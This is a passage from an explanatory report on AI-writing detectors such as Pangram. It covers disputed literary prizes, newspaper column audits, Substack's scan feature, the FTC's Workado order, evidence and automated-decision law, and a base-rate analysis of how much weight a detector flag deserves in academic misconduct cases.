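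Publishers can also buy automated screening. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* reports that Pangram works with PubShield, a platform that scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism. But some journals do very little. Kevin Munger, a journal editor and peer reviewer, received three papers to review within two months that he considered largely or substantially AI-generated. By his account, the journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says the editors told him they wouldn't act, and in some cases that they couldn't. He judged the papers by how the prose read, so these are suspicions too. His title suggests that editors can reject such papers for their faults, which doesn't require proving who wrote them.

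### Prize stories and the authors accused over them

A short story can't be checked for invented references and has no symbols its author could be asked to define, so literary prize organizers have only the text, the writer's account and any surviving drafts as evidence.

In May 2026 Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* reported strong evidence that AI wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. The story had won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to a post by Jessica, Pangram scored it as 100% AI-generated, and suggested heavy AI assistance in two of the other four winning stories. One commenter on the post noted that Nazir had denied using AI, and argued that the story's lush, vernacular prose was typical of what Granta publishes. The story's authorship is still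 disputed. The BBC reports that Nazir won the Commonwealth prize despite the allegations.

Suspicion also fell on one of the judges, the Jamaican author Sharma Taylor. *The serpent in the code* (Global Voices, 2026), citing an article in WIRED, reports that Pangram rated Taylor's blurb for Nazir's story "AI-assisted". A blurb is short, and "AI-assisted" might mean only that AI tidied a sentence. The rating doesn't show whether Taylor judged the story fairly.

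The Canadian-Haitian novelist Thélyson Orélien is no longer in the running for the Goncourt, France's top literary award, because of allegations that he used AI for his first novel, which he denies. Even if he later produced persuasive drafts, that year's prize would already have gone to someone else.

The Caine Prize was able to investigate because it had already made its award, and it confirmed Simbarashe Kundizeza as the winner after examining his drafts. One argument against him was that "The Blue Fighter" differed from his earlier work. He replies in ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) that writers change styles and can improve substantially in five or more years. Comparison with old work is therefore weaker evidence against a novelist than against a student whose last essay is a month old. The prize will require declarations about AI use from 2027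 and publish a process for handling concerns.

The strength of Pangram's flag against Kundizeza depends on the detector's false positive rate for contemporary African literary fiction, which nobody seems to have measured. If one prize entry in a hundred were AI-made and the advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 applied, a flag would give odds of about 90 to one that AI wrote the story. If the rate were 1% instead, the odds would be about even before anyone looked at a draft.

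In *Pangram is not an oracle*, Emily Bender (2026) criticizes people for drawing conclusions about a single text from a tool's overall accuracy. She also objects to an article on Pangram's website, "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", because its only evidence is Pangram's own scores. Bender finds it suspicious that Pangram reports no false positives on nearly 26,000 student essays, since perfect results often point to a flawed test. That suspicion is reasonable for any vendor's figures, but independent tests have also found false positive rates at or near zero on other kinds of writing.

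Her larger concern is racism. Radical Books Collective, which organizes literary events, shares that concern and named Nazir, Orélien, Kundizeza and Jerry Falade as Black authors targeted in AI or plagiarism scandals. A biased detector is only one possible cause. If people are quicker to scan a prizewinning story from Zimbabwe or Trinidad than one from London, African and Caribbean writers will face more accusations even from a detector that treats everyone's prose alike. Testing this would require knowing which stories people scanned and found clean, but people rarely publish those results.

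### Counting AI columns and accusing a columnist

In August 2026, a guest column in The Wall Street Journal provoked a controversy over AI writing. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the news site Semafor then ran a month of guest columns from the Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram labeled 10 of the 310 columns as at least 80% AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated.

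A count like this doesn't need confirmation from the individual writers. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector would be expected to wrongly flag 0.03 of 310 human-written columns, and even a 1% rate would produce only about three false flags. But even a few errors matter when columnists are named, because any one of them may have been wrongly flagged. A prominent guest columnist may also not know that a staff member used AI to draft her column, so her denial could be sincere but wrong.

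The earlier audit, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found that only five of 100 articles flagged by a detector disclosed AI use. It also found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims. An editor who receives a flagged column therefore has good reason to check its facts, and a false statement in it is a problem whether a person or an AI wrote it.

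### Substack's scan button

On 21 July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack made the AI detector Pangram available to its readers. When a reader selects "scan for AI text" from a post's menu, Substack displays the percentage of the post that Pangram attributes to AI. According to McPhee's (2026) *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, this works for posts published after 4:30 that afternoon. It also works for comments and notes, Substack's short posts, if they are longer than 100 words.

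Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, gave the reason for the platform's AI detection tool in an announcement called "Against Claudefishing". Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports his argument that readers who don't know AI wrote a post are giving their time to something no person made. He also acknowledged that "not all AI writing is slop", according to Gazetteer SF's *Substack adds AI detection tool to its platform*.

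Substack doesn't remove posts because of a scan, and its writers have more ways to respond than the NeurIPS authors did. Substack says they can run Pangram on a draft before publishing, turn off scanning for a particular post, and add a "How I make this" statement about their process. They can also flag or remove results they believe are wrong, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* (2026).

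These options give writers only limited protection. A reader who finds scanning turned off may take that as an admission of using AI, and a screenshot of a bad result can circulate after the writer has removed the result. Tech Trenches complains in *Substack AI detector* that the writer bears the consequences of a result while Substack bears none. Notes and comments can also be barely over the 100-word minimum, and false flags are more likely at that length.

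Letting writers remove results also makes the feature less useful to readers. A writer who publishes AI text under her own name can remove an accurate result as easily as an honest writer can remove a false one, so readers can learn little from a missing result.

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, went further that month and began to label posts automatically according to their Pangram score. Its earlier policy had relied on authors to disclose AI use. EA Forum (2026) reports that this failed because some people added needless disclosures and others claimed to have substantially edited text that they had barely touched. Moderators had been settling such questions with a private Pangram scan, which they found "remarkably accurate". An automatic label spares them from judging each post, but a wrongly labeled author has to object herself, after readers have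 seen the label.

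## Rules and procedures that limit a detector's authority

NeurIPS, Substack and the EA Forum each decided how much a Pangram score would count. The law mostly leaves such choices to institutions, but it limits what vendors can claim about a detector and what courts accept as evidence. In some places it also limits what an employer or a university can decide using software alone.

### The Workado order

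In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the detector company Workado from advertising accuracy it can't prove. Workado was formerly Content at Scale, whose tool labeled every document as human-written in the 2023 tests by Weber-Wulff and colleagues. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy on all types of AI text. The complaint alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI text, the model was right about 53% of the time.

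The published 53% figure doesn't establish an FTC official's claim that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If it is the share of AI text that the tool caught, the comparison also requires the false positive rate, which the FTC's analysis doesn't give. A detector that catches 53% of AI text is quite informative if it wrongly flags 1% of human text, but worthless if it wrongly flags 53%. Whatever the figure measures, it is far below the 98% that Workado advertised.

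Workado now needs competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well a detector works, including detectors for images and video. The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness matters because a test of last year's model may be of little use for judging this year's. Workado also had to email customers about the settlement, although it did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing, CyberScoop reports. The commissioners approved the final order 3–0, according to the FTC.

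The order applies only to one company's claims about its products. Other vendors are subject to the same ban on deceptive advertising, so they have reason to keep their test results. But even if a vendor advertises truthfully, a customer can still fail students based on the detector's score alone.

### Detector scores in court

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that have been reliably applied. A forensic analyst who uses a detector to form an opinion has to meet that test. A witness who only uploaded a file and read out the score may not have to, because Rule 702 does not clearly apply to someone who offers no expertise. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button".

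The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. In the revised draft, the party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. It would also have to give the other side advance notice. The committee's draft note suggests that judges consider, among other things:

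- whether the training data represents the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether someone else can reproduce or audit the result
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how it works.

A party relying on a detector with excellent results on novels would therefore still need evidence of its accuracy on the kind of document in dispute. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to find it unreliable in most cases. A party could overcome this by having an expert explain how the developers trained the system and show that validation studies found a low error rate. The best commercial detectors might meet that standard for ordinary prose, but probably not easily for lab reports.

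After receiving mixed comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Rule 707 and planned instead to consult technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The New York City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

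The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, to hold in reserve until courts need it. Only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes. A party who calls a video AI-generated would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. Under the current rule, that party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the video is authentic.

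The draft doesn't specify whether a detector's flag would be enough for the first step. If it were, challengers could try several detectors until one flagged the evidence. In NewsGuard's test of five image detectors, someone who tried them all would have got a flag on at least six of 15 authentic war photographs. This tactic would be much harder if the judge applied the questions in the Rule 707 note to the flag.

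University hearing boards don't have to follow these rules. The judge who cleared Orion Newby reviewed Adelphi's procedure but didn't rule on Turnitin's reliability. A board could still ask the same five questions when an instructor presents a detector score.

### Decisions made by software alone

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" comes close to banning detectors as arbiters, but only in the workplace. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Employers can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). The employer must also notify the employee and, on request, describe the employee data behind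 the decision. If a detector counts as such a system, a newspaper that fired a staff writer over a Pangram score would probably have to comply. The act wouldn't apply to a university disciplining a student who isn't its employee.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Expulsion would presumably be significant enough, but a lower mark on one essay might not be.

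An institution could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone approve every flag. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a detector's score if a university nearly always follows it. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still going through the EU's legislative process in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

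Under the EU's AI Act, systems that monitor and detect prohibited behavior by students during tests are high-risk, because they can affect the course of a person's education and career. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements that include human oversight, quality management and risk assessment, according to *EU Legislation*, a guide from the Danish university DTU.

Software that watches students through a webcam during an exam clearly belongs in the high-risk category. A detector that an instructor runs on a take-home essay is a less clear case, because the student didn't write the essay during a test in the usual sense. Systems that evaluate learning outcomes are also high-risk, so a detector might qualify if its score determines the grade. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system would remain in the category even if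 a human made the final decision.

These requirements do not protect students yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

### Laws that require detection

California requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to the public to provide a free tool for checking whether that system created or altered an image, video or recording. The law doesn't cover text, and the tool doesn't have to recognize other companies' output.

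Until September 2026, California's law used the term "AI detection tool" for a tool that looks for information the provider has embedded in a file. The legislature then renamed it a "disclosure verification tool" (amendment text in CalMatters, 2026), which is more accurate. The amendment also excludes minor changes such as cropping, brightening and resizing, but it doesn't list blurring the background. A news photograph that someone only brightened with AI therefore need not count as altered.

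From January 2027, large platforms in California must also check users' posts for embedded provenance data, according to GovBuddy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their output, including text, in a way that software can detect. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign the voluntary code also agree to provide a way to detect their own marked content, usually for free. Forensic detection, which tries to identify AI content without relying on these marks, is optional under the code. Slaughter and May's *Transparency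 of AI-generated content* reports that this is because the code describes forensic methods as not yet mature enough to meet the act's quality requirements.

China and India put more pressure on platforms to judge content themselves. Since September 2025, Chinese platforms have had to check the metadata of uploads for an AI label. If a post has no label and the user declares nothing, but the platform finds other signs of AI generation, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. India's February 2026 rules require large social media platforms to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and to use technical measures to verify the answer.

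Such duties give a platform reason to run a classifier on every upload. With ten million authentic uploads a day, a false positive rate of 1% would put wrong labels on 100,000 of them, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mislabel 1,000. China's word "suspected" at least signals doubt, but it may not reassure a user whose genuine video gets this label.

### Seven safeguards

An institution can limit a detector's authority through its own rules. The most basic safeguard is to test the detector on the institution's own documents. A university could run it on student papers written before ChatGPT, testing each common type of assignment separately. But students own their work, and the University of Kentucky advises that sharing it with a company that has no contract with the university requires their consent.

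When an institution sets its policy cap, it helps to start with the number of people the cap could affect. At a university that checks 50,000 human-written essays a year, a cap of 0.5% permits 250 false flags a year. Limiting them to five requires a cap of 0.01%. If the detector misses too much AI text at that setting, the university may be right not to use it.

A minimum text length prevents verdicts on passages too short to judge. Short passages cause more false positives and make AI text harder to recognize. In the NeurIPS chairs' test on ten ChatGPT papers, Pangram's average score fell from 100% to 62% with windows of about 50 words. A minimum of 300 words would rule out many of the worst cases. It would also leave short answers unchecked, so an instructor worried about those would need a different kind of assignment.

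An "inconclusive" result can cover scores between a clear pass and a clear flag. It protects people only if it carries no consequences. Under such a rule, Ailsa Ostovitz's score of 30.76% would not have lowered her grade. NeurIPS instead demanded evidence from authors whose scores fell in the middle band. A detector that makes confident errors on unfamiliar writing will also seldom place those errors in the middle band.

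Requiring independent evidence is probably the best way to stop a detector's result from deciding a case by itself. That evidence has to be something other than the style of the flagged text, such as an invented source or a student's inability to explain her own argument. Instructors should need it before they accuse a student, rather than only at the hearing, as happened at Washington State.

Disclosure gives the accused person something specific to answer. That person needs the tool's name and version, the date, the settings, the full report and whatever the institution knows about the tool's error rate on similar work. The settings can determine the outcome, as the window length did for many NeurIPS papers. The institution should also keep the original report, because the vendor may have replaced the model by the time of an appeal.

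An appeal needs to go to someone who neither made the accusation nor decided the case. That person should be able to consider new evidence and overturn the finding, not just confirm that the detector's score was high. Suspending the penalty until the appeal ends would keep students from losing a job over a case they later win.

### What drafts, interviews and signatures prove

A version history shows that a text grew in a file over time. It can be persuasive if it records weeks of false starts and reorganized paragraphs. But a student can retype a chatbot's essay from a second screen, pausing and revising as she goes, so the history doesn't prove where the sentences came from. A large pasted block doesn't prove AI use either, since some people draft in one program and submit from another.

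Some schools require students to produce drafts or version histories to avoid failing, according to the ABA Journal. This burdens people who write by hand, work offline or overwrite a single file, and it is especially unfair if nobody told the students to keep those records. The requirement is much easier for everyone to meet if the instructor announces it on the first day and the course uses software that saves versions automatically, though students still have to let an instructor see their unfinished thoughts.

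Questioning a student about her essay can show whether she understands it and can explain the choices in it. Good questions are specific, such as why she dropped a source or what would weaken her argument. But a student who carefully studied a chatbot's essay might also answer well, and one who wrote her own might freeze, forget what she wrote a month ago, or struggle to speak in a second language.

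Interviewing a class of 100 students for 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. Interviewing only the students whom the detector flags takes less time, but a false flag then puts an honest student through an interview that her unflagged classmates avoid. The University of Kentucky recommends making time within an assignment for students to talk about their work or process, which makes the conversation less of an interrogation.

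An instructor who watches a student write learns much more about how the student produced that text than any detector could show. But the supervised text offers only a comparison when the question is who wrote an earlier essay, and a student with a hidden phone can defeat the supervision. The University of Kentucky warns that paper-only work can create barriers for some students, so a fair rule needs exceptions for students with disabilities.

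A valid signature in the provenance record of a photograph, video or recording shows which device or program signed the file and what changes it recorded afterward. It doesn't show that the caption describes the scene accurately, and someone could use a signing camera to photograph a screen. If someone has removed the metadata, a watermark or a fingerprint of the image can sometimes help locate a copy of the record stored elsewhere, as TechInformed explains.

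Provenance favors people with new equipment and the right software. California won't require camera and phone makers to support it until 2028. Provenance could also endanger someone who films a crime or an abuse by officials and needs to stay anonymous. California's law generally forbids the verification tools from displaying personal information without the person's consent. Anyone who consents must be warned that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation.

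### Who has to prove what

All of this evidence is easiest to get from the person under suspicion. If a student has to produce drafts to avoid a penalty after a detector flags her work, the score has shifted the burden of proof to her, even if the university says that a score only opens an inquiry. A student who can't produce any drafts is no better off than if the detector had decided the case.

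The argument for asking accused students for evidence is that institutions need a workable way to enforce their rules. Instructors can't observe how students write at home. If they had to prove AI use without asking the student for anything, a student who cheated could avoid a penalty by staying silent. The student is also most likely to have the evidence. The draft deepfake rule for federal courts partly accepts this reasoning. It requires the person offering a video to prove that it is authentic, but only after the challenger has shown a good reason to doubt it.

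The two positions differ less than they seem to if the institution can ask for evidence without requiring it. An instructor can ask for drafts and count them as evidence if they exist, without treating their absence as proof of guilt. The institution would still have to meet its standard of proof on all the evidence together. Some cheats would escape, particularly those who answer questions well. Honest students would still face the stress of an inquiry, but those with no records would have a reasonable chance of being cleared.

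### One flagged essay under two rules

Suppose a detector flags a student's essay. If the detector has the error rates from the earlier example and AI wrote one essay in ten, there is a 90.9% chance that AI wrote the flagged essay.

If the university decides by the score alone, she gets a zero that day. About ten of these decisions will be right for every one that is wrong, and the university will never learn which ones were wrong.

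If the score only opens an inquiry, the instructor sends the student the report and asks to meet. She wrote the essay in a single file and has no version history. At the meeting she explains her argument and sources well, so the instructor asks her to write a short piece under supervision, and its style resembles the essay's. The table uses invented but plausible figures for how often AI users and honest students would produce each result.

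| Evidence | Share of AI users | Share of honest students | Chance of AI after this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags the essay | 90% | 1% | 90.9% |
| She has no version history | 60% | 30% | 95.2% |
| She explains the essay well | 10% | 80% | 71.4% |
| Her supervised writing is similar | 15% | 60% | 38.5% |

The missing history makes her guilt somewhat more likely, but by far less than a hearing board might assume, because many honest students don't have one either. After the interview, the evidence still favors guilt. A university that stopped there would penalize her if it applied a "more likely than not" standard, but not if it required strong evidence. The supervised writing brings the chance of guilt below half, so she should keep her grade under either standard.

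These steps assume that the pieces of evidence are independent once it is known whether the student used AI. That is only roughly true, since a capable student who cheated may still do well in both an interview and supervised writing. The final figure could therefore be too low.

An inquiry can also strengthen the case against a student who cheated. If the student had no draft history and couldn't explain her essay, the chance that AI wrote it would be about 99% based on the same figures, and the university could defend a penalty without relying mainly on the detector.

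Letting the score decide takes almost no time. In the earlier example, the detector flags 990 of 10,000 essays, so a one-hour inquiry into each would take 990 hours. If the false positive rate were 1 in 10,000, the detector would flag about 901 essays, and the university would spend roughly 900 hours to protect one honest student. Some universities would decide that this isn't worth it.

But in those hours of inquiry, investigators could also establish things that the detector can't, such as whether the course allowed what the student did. They could also test the advertised error rate. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would falsely flag about one of 9,000 human essays. If investigators found convincing evidence that 20 flagged students had written their own essays, the real rate would be at least 1 in 450.
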